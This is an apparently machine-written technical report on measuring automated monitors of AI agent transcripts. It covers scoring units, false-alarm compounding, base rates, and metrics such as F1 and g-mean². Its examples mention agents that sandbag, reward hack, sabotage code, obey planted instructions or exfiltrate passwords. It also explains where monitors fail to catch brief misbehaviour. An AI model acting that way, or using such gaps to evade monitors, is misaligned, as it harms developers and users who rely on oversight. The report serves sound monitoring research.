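# Measuring monitors that look for brief misbehaviour in long AI transcripts

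## What a monitor reads and how it is scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, using software tools to open files, run commands and search the web. It picks its next action based on the results. Agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for, or that their instructions forbid. A monitor is an automated system that reads the record of an agent's work, or the numbers inside the model while it works, and scores how likely it is that the agent misbehaved. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and strategies that no one approved as things monitoring should catch. A flag from a monitor can trigger an automatic safeguard or send the record to a person for review.

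AI developers now oversee the agents they run in-house mainly with AI monitors, often built from their own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

### The transcript

A transcript is the full record of a run, and coding agents keep one by default. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both products' logs contained the user's messages, the model's reasoning, its remarks to the user, its tool calls with their arguments, and the tools' results. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that a model writes before it acts. Both products encrypt it in their logs, so someone with only the log file can't monitor it.

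The record is divided into steps. In each step, the agent typically reasons a little, takes an action and gets a result. For example, it notes that a test is failing, runs a command to print the test file, and receives the file. The result becomes part of what the model reads at the next step. One user request can lead to dozens of steps.

Where a transcript ends is partly a matter of definition. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers, with about 2 million tool calls. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, a second agent with its own transcript. Anyone scoring a monitor on such sessions has to decide whether the subagent's work belongs to the same case.

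Transcript lengths vary widely. Zhu and colleagues counted the steps in each session that followed a tool result rather than a user message. The median session had 15 such steps, the 90th percentile was 135 and the 99th was 1,107. The median step took in 875 tokens of new input and produced 214 tokens of output. (A token averages about three quarters of an English word.) At that rate a transcript reaches 500,000 tokens after about 460 steps, which is long for a session but not extremely rare. Martin and Roger report in *Classifier Context Rot* that the coding transcripts a monitor has to classify often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier test collections rarely included transcripts longer than 100,000.

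Token totals overstate the length of a transcript because the model rereads the conversation at every step. In the trace that Zhu and colleagues released, 52.6 billion of the 54.9 billion input tokens were stored history. In this report, a transcript's length counts each piece of text only once, unlike the token total billed for a session. A transcript can also be longer than the agent's context ever was, because the software sometimes replaces a nearly full context with a summary and continues from there. This happened at least once in 9.7% of the sessions.

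People read too slowly to check all this. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a paper on supervising several coding agents at once, puts average adult reading speed at roughly 5.3 tokens a second, so 500,000 tokens would take about 26 hours. People also don't reliably notice problems in what they do read. *ParallelPilot* cites an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted malicious code even when shown explicit warnings from a monitor.

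### Prompted models, probes and fixed rules

The most common way to automate the reading of transcripts is to use another language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. The operator writes a prompt that explains what counts as misbehaviour, adds the transcript, and takes the model's reply as the verdict. The reply may be a yes or no, or a suspicion score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines such a monitor as a pair of a prompt and a model. Under this definition, changing the prompt creates a new monitor with its own error rates.

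A monitor's performance also depends on which parts of the transcript it sees. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or all messages. In almost every setting tested, monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Recall measured with access to the reasoning therefore can't be used as an estimate of recall without it.

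Prompted models are expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the monitored one could double the cost of running it. Some designs save money by running the monitor less often. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on steering coding agents, describes monitors that call a language model after every fixed number of steps, while the agent continues without waiting for the answer.

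A probe is far cheaper. As a language model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that engineers train on those lists. In the simplest design, a linear probe, training finds one weight for each number in the list. If *x*ⱼ is the list for token *j*, *w* the list of weights and *n* the number of tokens, the raw score for the whole text is

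score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ).

Each product *w*·*x*ⱼ is a score for one token, and averaging is the aggregation rule, which turns many scores into one. Other rules are possible, and the choice matters a good deal in a long text. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

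Those probes screened users' messages for requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes can also target the model's own conduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking while the model is still running. A model is reward hacking when it games the measure of success instead of doing the task. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) applied probes to an agent that had just read a tool result containing planted instructions, and tried to predict whether the agent would obey them.

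Fixed rules are the oldest of these methods and the easiest to understand. An engineer writes down a pattern of actions, and software checks the transcript for it. *Cadence* gives the example of LivePlan, a system that represents an agent's actions as a graph, detects loops and skipped phases of work, and blocks the next action in severe cases. A rule gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute to run, but it covers only the patterns that somebody thought to write down. Engineers must also adjust LivePlan by hand for every new agent, because each agent has its own set of possible actions.

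Developers combine these methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of the company's internal system, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Kramár and colleagues built a smaller version in which a prompted model judged only the cases where the probe's score fell in an uncertain middle band. A stack like this can be measured as a single monitor, because it takes in transcripts and outputs flags.

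### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

According to Gao, an operator deploys a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold. The score is a number that rises with suspicion, and the threshold is the value above which the monitor raises a flag. The operator can set a probe's threshold anywhere. A prompted model that answers only yes or no has no adjustable threshold, so the operator can make it stricter or laxer only by rewording the prompt or changing the model.

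Measuring a monitor also requires transcripts with known correct labels, which are hard to get. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test collection for language-model monitors, names the lack of fully verifiable, trustworthy labels as a central difficulty of the field. It tests detection (whether a case contains misbehaviour) but not localisation (where in the transcript the misbehaviour is).

Take a toy test set of 12 transcripts, 4 with misbehaviour and 8 clean. A monitor gives the misbehaving ones scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The clean ones get 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. With the threshold at 0.35 the monitor flags five transcripts, and every transcript in the set falls under one of four outcomes:

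- true positive: it contains misbehaviour and the monitor flags it (3 transcripts);
- false negative: it contains misbehaviour and the monitor passes it (1, the one at 0.30);
- false positive: it is clean and the monitor flags it (2, at 0.70 and 0.40);
- true negative: it is clean and the monitor passes it (6).

The usual metrics are fractions made from these counts. Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of misbehaving transcripts that the monitor flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of clean transcripts that it flags, here 2 of 8, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain misbehaviour, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both have the true positives as the numerator and differ only in the denominator. Precision is the only one of the three whose denominator mixes misbehaving and clean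 transcripts, so it depends on how many of each the test set contains.

F1 folds precision and recall into one number. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives. At a threshold of 0.35, it is 6/9, or 0.67. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the smaller of the two, so a monitor with excellent recall and dismal precision, or the reverse, can't have a high F1.

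All of these figures belong to one threshold. Moving it changes them, although the monitor's scores stay the same:

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 75% | 25% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.28 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 100% | 25% | 67% | 0.80 |
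| 0.12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 62.5% | 44% | 0.62 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the monitor flags nothing. As the threshold falls, each misbehaving transcript it passes moves the curve up by a quarter, and each clean one moves it right by an eighth. The curve ends at the top right corner, where the monitor flags everything. The four rows of the table are points on this curve.

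Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, the AUROC. Gao gives a formula for this area as the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. The toy set has 4 × 8 = 32 such pairs. The misbehaving transcripts at 0.95 and 0.80 each outscore all 8 clean ones, the one at 0.60 outscores 7, and the one at 0.30 outscores 6. The total is 29 of 32 pairs, so the area is 0.91. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

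### A million transcripts

A third of the toy set contains misbehaviour, and nothing in the set depends on transcript length. The case that matters for AI agents is very different, and one worked example will represent it throughout.

Suppose that a developer's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts, each with 400 steps and 500,000 tokens. In 100 of them, the agent misbehaves in a single step of 200 tokens. For example, it might copy a file of passwords to an outside address about halfway through an ordinary debugging session. The other 999,900 transcripts are clean. For any monitor that classifies whole transcripts, the true positives and false negatives will add up to 100, and the false positives and true negatives will add up to 999,900.

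The numbers are invented, and rounded to keep the arithmetic simple, but they are plausible. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 400 steps would fall between the 90th and the 99th percentile, and 200 tokens is close to what a model writes in a median step. The main simplification is that every transcript is equally long, when most real sessions are much shorter.

Misbehaviour is rare here in two ways. First, only 100 in 1,000,000 transcripts (0.01%) contain any, so a person opening transcripts at random would go through 10,000, on average, to find one. Second, the misbehaving passage makes up only one step in 400 of a bad transcript, or one token in 2,500. At 5.3 tokens a second, the whole transcript would take 26 hours to read and the misbehaving passage 38 seconds.

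Either kind of rarity could occur without the other. An agent that cut one small corner in nearly every session would produce many bad transcripts, each almost entirely innocent. An agent that rarely misbehaved, but did so from its first step to its last, would produce a few transcripts that were bad throughout. The running example has both kinds of rarity, and they affect different parts of a measurement. The scarcity of bad transcripts affects how far a flag can be trusted and how many real cases there are to learn from. Because the bad passage is also brief, the monitor may miss it, or a reviewer may not be able to find what triggered the flag.

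Test transcripts tend to be shorter than these, and a much larger share of them are bad. The bad ones are usually synthetic, because a developer has no real cases before deployment. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. To predict how a monitor will do on the million transcripts, a developer has only its scores on such a test set, such as recall, precision, F1 or the area under a curve. The developer needs to know which of these scores would still hold, or could be converted into ones that hold, when one transcript in 10,000 is bad and only one in 2,500 of its tokens is part of the misbehaviour.

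## The unit that is scored: token, step or whole transcript

Recall and the false positive rate are both shares, so they depend on what one counts. The toy test set counted transcripts. A monitor that scores each step, or a probe that scores each token, makes other counts possible. Whatever counts as one case is the scoring unit: a token, a step, a window of text or a whole transcript. A step is positive if the agent misbehaves in it, and a token is positive if it lies inside the misbehaving passage. In the running example, the choice of unit gives these figures:

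| Scoring unit | Units in total | Positive units | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Step | 400 million | 100 | 1 in 4 million |
| Token | 500 billion | 20,000 | 1 in 25 million |

All three rows describe the same 100 acts.

A monitor's score also depends on the unit, and changing the unit can reverse the ranking of two monitors. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares probes that check a language model's responses for unsafe content. Four of the probes share a base model, an architecture and training data, and differ only in training method. The researchers computed the AUROC both over single tokens and over whole responses, scoring each response by its highest token score. On average over three test collections, the probe trained with a method called Kelp ranked first of the four by response, at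 0.991, and last by token, at 0.919. Ant Group's own method scored 0.989 by response and 0.948 by token.

The response-level AUROC doesn't measure where in a response the flags fall, because each response is scored by its highest token score, which is the same wherever it occurs. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows this by randomly shuffling the token scores within each response. The shuffle moves the flags to arbitrary positions, but the AUROC does not change.

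### How false alarms compound

A monitor that checks every step gets a fresh chance to raise a false alarm at every step. Suppose that it falsely flags a clean step with probability *f*, that its errors are independent, and that one flagged step is enough to flag the transcript. It passes one clean step with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* clean steps in a row with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. It therefore flags a clean transcript with probability

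1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

An *f* of 0.1% sounds excellent. But 0.999 to the power of 400 is 0.67, so the monitor flags 33% of clean 400-step transcripts, or about 330,000 in the running example. To bring that down to 1%, *f* has to be about 0.0025%, one false flag in 40,000 steps. A probe that flags a transcript on the strength of any single token has 500,000 chances per transcript, and could afford one false flag in 50 million tokens. (For small rates there is a shortcut: divide the transcript rate you want by the number of units.)

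Scoring by transcript also inflates recall. A bad transcript in the running example has 399 clean steps, and a false alarm on any of them counts as a detection. If the monitor catches the bad step half the time, its recall by transcript is 1 − 0.5 × 0.999³⁹⁹, or 66%. A monitor that never catches the bad step would still have a recall of 33%. Its false positive rate would also be 33%, so readers can see the failure only by comparing the two rates.

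Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how much the false positive rate rises when classifiers judge a language model's response so far after every token, instead of once when it is finished. In the token-by-token test, a response counted as flagged once a set number of tokens had drawn a flag (whichever number from one to ten worked best on separate data). The share of benign responses flagged rose from 6.7% to 36.8% for a classifier with 7 billion parameters, and from 1.9% to 20.8% for one with 1.5 billion. Compounding does not explain all of the rise, because the classifiers had trained only on complete responses, and an unfinished text can look worse than the whole. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers also trained on token labels flagged only 2.3% of benign responses when it judged token by token.

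A monitor can score well on finished text and still raise many false alarms along the way. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested moderation models on responses that included the chain of thought, checking the text after each sentence. WildGuard had an F1 of 95.4% on the finished responses, but it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point before the end.

Training can remove this effect, at least on short texts. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared their detector with their own reproduction of Kelp on six combinations of language model and test collection. When any single token could trigger a flag, Kelp's false positive rate rose in all six, in one case from 2.6% to 7.5%, while TRACE's rose in only one. TRACE calculates its running score with the compounding formula, using a separate probability for each token, and training compares the final score with the label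 of the whole response. Training therefore lowers the token probabilities on safe text until the compounded score is low.

### When errors cluster

Steps in the same transcript are not independent, although it is convenient to assume they are. An agent that spends its session testing the company's own login page for weaknesses will do suspicious-looking things at many more steps than an agent that renames variables.

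Suppose that 5% of clean transcripts look suspicious, and that the monitor falsely flags 2% of the steps in these and no steps anywhere else. Averaged over all steps, *f* is still 0.1%. But almost every suspicious-looking transcript gets at least one flag and the others get none, so the monitor flags 5% of clean transcripts instead of 33%. It still makes 400,000 false flags, about eight in each suspicious-looking transcript.

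Clustering of false flags always lowers the false-positive rate by transcript. With *f* at 0.1% and 400 steps, that rate can range from 0.1%, if the monitor flags either every step of a transcript or none, to 40%, if no transcript gets more than one false flag. Independent false flags give a rate of 33%, close to the top of the range.

Li and colleagues' measurements show that errors cluster strongly. Benign responses in their dataset averaged 216 words. If the larger classifier had made errors independently on each word at its 6.7% rate, a response of that length would have received about 14 false flags, usually enough to trip the rule at any setting they tried. But 63% of benign responses did not trip it. Successive judgements are based on nearly the same text, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

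The formula therefore gives a pessimistic figure for planning, and the true share of clean transcripts flagged may be several times lower. It can only be measured by running the monitor on whole clean transcripts and counting how many it flags. Converting a transcript-level rate to a step-level rate is no more reliable, since a monitor that flags 1% of clean transcripts may well have a step-level rate far above 0.0025%.

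### Pooling steps or averaging transcripts

There are two ways to turn step-level results from many transcripts into one number. Micro-averaging pools the steps of all transcripts and computes the metric once. Macro-averaging computes the metric for each transcript and then takes the mean, so every transcript has the same weight.

A test set might contain ten clean transcripts, nine with 100 steps and no false flags, and one with 9,100 steps and 91 false flags. Pooling all the steps gives a false positive rate of 91 in 10,000, or 0.91%, while averaging the ten transcripts' separate rates gives 0.1%. Both are correct, but the pooled rate depends almost entirely on the longest transcript. This matters in practice because real sessions vary so much in length. In the coding sessions described earlier, a session at the 99th percentile for length counts as much in a pooled rate as 74 sessions of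 median length.

Recall can go wrong in the same way. If a monitor catches one misbehaving passage of 10,000 tokens and misses ten passages of 200 tokens each, its pooled recall by token is 83%, although it caught only one of the eleven passages. The problem arises in training too. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes weights that add up to the same total for every response, so that long responses don't dominate what the probe learns.

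Pooling steps can also raise a monitor's score if its ratings merely track position in the transcript. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tests whether models detect errors in their own reasoning. It labels every step from the first failure onwards as an error, so late steps are errors more often than early ones. Over the pooled steps, a detector that used only the step's position had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.74, depending on the model. Among steps at the same position, the models' own ratings had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56, which is close to guessing.

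Step-level recall can't be macro-averaged over clean transcripts, because they have no positive steps and their recall is zero divided by zero. Scoring only the bad transcripts avoids this, but the result then leaves out false alarms on clean ones. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) pools tokens instead of macro-averaging, but it too computes AUROC only on incorrect responses. In the running example, scoring only the bad transcripts would keep 40,000 steps, one in 400 of them positive, and drop the other 399,960,000.

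Even "macro F1" can mean either the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall or the average of the F1 scores of single runs. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) scored systems that look for the faulty steps in coding agents' runs, and seems to use both meanings. The full system with Claude Sonnet 4 had a macro-averaged precision of 40.5%, a recall of 54.9% and an F1 of 46.6%, which is the harmonic mean of the other two. A simpler version had 20.5%, 26.2% and 19.2%, where the harmonic mean would be 23.0%. A harmonic mean can't be lower than both of its inputs, so the 19.2% looks like an average of single-run F1 scores. The full system is clearly better either way, but about four points of the gap in F1 seem to come from calculating it differently.

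### False alarms per million tokens

Engineers who work with continuous signals have long lacked a natural unit to score. A seizure detector may process a brain recording that lasts for days, and a smart speaker has to pick out its wake word from the sound in a room. Engineers can cut an hour of signal into 3,600 one-second windows or 360 ten-second windows. Ten false alarms in that hour are then a false positive rate of 0.28% or 2.8%, for the same detector on the same recording. Engineers in these fields therefore commonly report false alarms per hour or per day. That rate doesn't depend on the window length, and users can see from it how often to expect a false alarm.

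For transcripts, the natural counterpart is false alarms per million tokens. The monitor with *f* = 0.1% raises an average of 0.4 false alarms in a clean transcript of 500,000 tokens, or 0.8 per million. Over the 500 billion tokens of the running example, that comes to 400,000 false alarms.

The rate can also be used to compare results from test sets whose transcripts differ in length. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of λ per million tokens, the monitor flags a clean transcript of *L* million tokens with probability 1 − e^(−λ*L*). When λ is 0.8, this probability is 33% for 500,000 tokens, as before, and 1.6% for 20,000. A developer who reported only the share of the shorter transcripts flagged would make the monitor look about twenty times better than it is on the longer ones.

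One weakness of a rate per length is that it depends on what counts as one alarm. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares a detector that raises a flag when a single token crosses the threshold with one that does so only after two unsafe tokens in a row. Their raw counts would mean different things, and the paper instead compares them at equal false-alarm budgets. Fifty flagged tokens within one step are a single alarm to the reviewer, so a sensible rule would count them once.

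The rate per token may also vary with length. Garg and colleagues sorted safe responses into fifths by length, and on one of their two test collections both detectors made most of their false positives in the longest fifth. Longer texts would produce more false positives even at a constant rate per token, so this result alone doesn't show that the rate rises with length. The rate also doesn't show whether false positives are clustered in a few transcripts. A rate of 0.8 per million tokens fits both the monitor that flags 33% of clean transcripts and the one that flags 5%, and a developer needs to know that percentage to decide how many reviewers to hire.

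### Whether finer units are more informative

One argument for scoring the finest unit available is that anyone with token scores can compute a transcript score from them, but not the reverse. Finer scoring also reveals monitor failures that a transcript-level score hides. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied long attempts at hard mathematics problems. One of their probes separated attempts that ended in a wrong answer from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.81. They then looked for the step at which a failed attempt became unrecoverable, but no single probe they tested found it more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step using only the attempt's length.

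The argument holds for scores, but an evaluation also needs labels, and labels get worse as the unit shrinks. To label single tokens, Li, Sheng and colleagues had a language model mark the harmful sentences, then automatically labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. Ant Group's researchers inspected these labels by hand and found substantial noise. They point out that harm usually lies in a combination of words, so a single token often has no stable label.

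Sentences are better, though they also depend on context. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, labelled 56,931 sentences from chains of thought. A remark that something is illegal counts as a genuine acknowledgement of risk if the model goes on to refuse, and as an empty disclaimer if it goes on to help. (Their finding that monitors do worse at finer "granularity" is about narrower categories of behaviour, and has nothing to do with shorter stretches of text.)

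Copying a transcript's label to all of its steps saves labelling work but mislabels many steps. *SCOPE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined agents shopping in a simulated online store and found that 29.8% of the steps in successful runs were mistakes, while 42.4% of the steps in failed runs were correct. In the running example, copying labels would increase the number of steps labelled positive from 100 to 40,000.

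Scoring small units also makes the dataset look larger than it is. The 100 bad transcripts contain 20,000 positive tokens, but a monitor tends to catch or miss the tokens in a passage together, so there are only about 100 independent cases.

Yu and colleagues also argue that token-level monitors raise too many false alarms because they act on fragments of meaning, but their own results don't support this. They tested two versions of the moderation model Qwen3Guard, one built to judge token by token and the other to judge complete responses. The token-level version raised fewer false alarms on all five test collections, although it was slower to catch unsafe text. The kind of text a monitor was trained to read seems to matter more here than the size of the unit.

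A better test of a unit is whether harm occurs, or can be blocked, at that scale. In the running example, the agent does the harm by sending off the password file, in one tool call within one step. A safeguard that blocks actions also works on steps. Neither the harm nor the blocking happens at the level of a single token. A monitor that flags 20 of the 200 tokens in every passage of misbehaviour has a recall of 10% by token and 100% by step, but flagging the other 180 would not help the safeguard or a reviewer.

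Reviewers open transcripts, so their workload is best counted in transcripts. But flagging a whole transcript gives them little help in finding the misbehaviour, because the transcript takes 26 hours to read, while an average step of 1,250 tokens takes about four minutes. For an act like the theft of the passwords, a monitor's results are most useful when they give false alarms by transcript and hits by step. If an agent quietly does a slightly worse job from start to finish, there is no single step to detect, so hits also have to be counted by transcript.

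## Prevalence and the metrics that depend on it

Suppose that the developer's monitor flags 95% of the transcripts that contain misbehaviour and 1% of the clean ones. In the running example, it raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false alarms (1% of the 999,900 clean transcripts). Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged transcripts contain misbehaviour, so the precision is 0.9%.

### Precision by Bayes' rule

The calculation works for any monitor. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and π for prevalence. Among *N* transcripts, π*N* contain misbehaviour and the monitor flags *r*π*N* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are clean and it flags *f*(1 − π)*N* of those. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives

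precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given misbehaviour into the probability of misbehaviour given a flag. It is easier to see what a flag contributes if one writes the rule in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (*r*/*f*) × π/(1 − π).

A flag multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by *r*/*f*, which is 95 here. This is strong evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them only to 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105.

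Better recall hardly improves precision, which would rise from 0.94% to 0.99% if the monitor caught all 100 cases. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 8.7%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0095%, less than one clean transcript in 10,000.

The base-rate fallacy is judging how likely a flag is to be right without considering how rare the flagged behaviour is. Someone commits it if they hear "95% recall, 1% false positives" and conclude that a flag is probably right. Stefan Axelsson brought the point into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). An intrusion detection system reads a network's activity logs and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attacks, each leaving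 traces in ten records, for a total of 20. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that recognised all 20 could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 clean records. With 70% recall and the same false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that such systems were limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise attacks.

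A log record is more like a step than a transcript. In the running example, one step in 4 million is positive, which makes positive steps 80 times rarer than Axelsson's positive records. For the same two thirds of its flags to be correct, a monitor that caught every bad step could raise only one false flag in about 8 million clean steps.

### Which metrics move

The table shows the same monitor, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, on five collections of transcripts that differ only in prevalence.

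| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.97 | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.93 | 98.6% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 49% | 0.65 | 99.0% | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.16 | 99.0% | 0.94 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 99.0% | 0.94 |

Precision falls from 99% to 0.9%, which also lowers F1. This monitor would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test set that is half misbehaviour, but its F1 on the developer's million transcripts is 0.02.

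Accuracy, the share of all transcripts that the monitor classifies correctly, instead rises slightly as misbehaviour gets rarer, because it then depends almost entirely on how the monitor classifies clean transcripts. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a monitor that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.99%, which is higher than that of the monitor in the table.

Recall and the false positive rate don't change with prevalence, so the area under the ROC curve, which is computed from them, doesn't either. The last column, g-mean², is recall times the true negative rate (the share of clean transcripts that the monitor passes, or 1 − *f*). It is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94 in every row.

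The precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold, also depends on prevalence because precision does. Random scores give an area under this curve about equal to the prevalence, which is 0.5 on a balanced test and 0.0001 in the running example, whereas they give an ROC area of 0.5 at any prevalence. A precision-recall area of 0.3 would therefore be worse than chance on the balanced test but 3,000 times the chance level on the developer's transcripts.

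### Why OpenAI uses g-mean²

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compares OpenAI's models, and some from other companies, by how well a monitor can predict a given property of their behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on an impossible coding task. Different models misbehave at different rates, and a single model's rate can change during training. If the comparison used F1 or accuracy, a model's score would change when it misbehaved less, even if its reasoning was as easy to read as before.

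The blog post *CoT monitorability* illustrates this with five imaginary models that cheat at rates from 90% down to 1%. The monitor has 99% recall and a 99% true negative rate on all of them, but its F1 falls from 0.99 on the model that cheats most to 0.66 on the one that cheats least. (The post reports 0.33 for the latter, but its own formula gives 0.66.) Someone reading only the F1 scores would conclude that the model that cheats least was the hardest to monitor.

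F1 also leaves out true negatives, so a useless monitor can score well on a test set where misbehaviour is common. A monitor that flags every transcript has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). This is 0.67 on a balanced test set and above 0.999 at a prevalence of 99.9%. The same monitor's g-mean² is always 0, because it flags every clean transcript.

The g-mean is the square root of the product of recall and the true negative rate. Guan and colleagues squared it, leaving just the product, to penalise failures more sharply and to make the number easier to interpret. Their monitors' true negative rates were usually close to 1, so the product was close to recall. Flagging at random scores at most 0.25, which is what a coin toss scores (0.5 × 0.5).

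OpenAI has since released code for the metric and promised to publish monitorability results in the system cards of future reasoning models. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues also chose the metric over F1 for their set of tests of methods for analysing chains of thought. In one test, the monitor had to predict whether a model was about to stop reasoning. Half the cases were positive, but two of the prompted monitors, which answered only yes or no, answered yes in 97% and 100% of all cases. The monitor that always answered yes would still have had an F1 of 0.67.

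The usual objection to multiplying recall by the true negative rate is that different pairs of values can give the same product. yongzx compares a monitor that has a recall of 0.64 and a true negative rate of 1.0 with one that has 0.8 for both. Both products are 0.64, but the first monitor misses 36% of the misbehaviour, which could be unacceptable in a safety-critical setting even though it never raises a false alarm.

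When misbehaviour is rare, the ranking in this example reverses, and the monitor that misses more cases is the better of the two. In the million transcripts, it finds 64 cases with no false alarms, so reviewers open 64 transcripts. The other monitor finds 80 cases but also raises 199,980 false alarms, which gives it a precision of 0.04%. Few developers could use it as the only filter before human review.

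A less obvious weakness of g-mean² is that it barely changes with the improvements that matter most at low prevalence. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% raises the monitor's g-mean² only from 0.940 to 0.950, but it cuts false alarms from 9,999 to 100 and lifts precision from 0.9% to 49%. The metric suits OpenAI's purpose, which is to compare how readable different models are, but predicting a reviewer's workload requires the false positive rate itself, to several decimal places.

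Prevalence can still affect a metric whose formula leaves it out, because rare positives are harder to label. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe an example from a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. The test ran each problem many times with and without a prompt that encouraged sandbagging, and kept the problems where the model seemed to sandbag more often with the prompt. Late in training, g-mean² appeared to drop because the model had almost stopped sandbagging. Most of the apparent cases were chance variation between runs, and the monitor was penalised for not detecting them. The researchers now use some of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the rest to compute the metric. After this change, too few problems from late in training qualified for them to report a result.

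A labelling error too rare to notice on a balanced test can also halve measured recall in the running example. Suppose the labels are right for all 100 bad transcripts but wrong for one in every 10,000 clean ones. That adds 100 clean transcripts to those labelled bad. The monitor flags 95 of the truly bad transcripts and correctly passes almost all of the mislabelled ones, so its measured recall is about 48% instead of 95%.

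### What an ROC area of 0.99 leaves open

An ROC area of 0.99 means that a random misbehaving transcript scores higher than a random clean one 99% of the time. But at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, this comparison is not very informative, because there are 9,999 clean transcripts for each misbehaving one.

A standard model of scores shows what is left. Assume that the scores of clean transcripts follow a normal distribution, that those of misbehaving transcripts follow another with the same spread, and that the two means are *d* standard deviations apart. The ROC area is then Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and an area of 0.99 requires *d* = 3.29. To let through only one clean transcript in 10,000, the threshold has to be 3.72 standard deviations above the clean mean. That puts it 0.43 above the mean of the misbehaving transcripts, and only 33% of them score higher.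 The same monitor has these operating points:

| False positive rate | Recall | False alarms in the running example | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 100 | 25% |

Raising the area to 0.999 would raise recall in the last row to 74%. The increase is only 0.009, which looks like rounding in a results table, but the monitor would find 41 more cases with no more false alarms.

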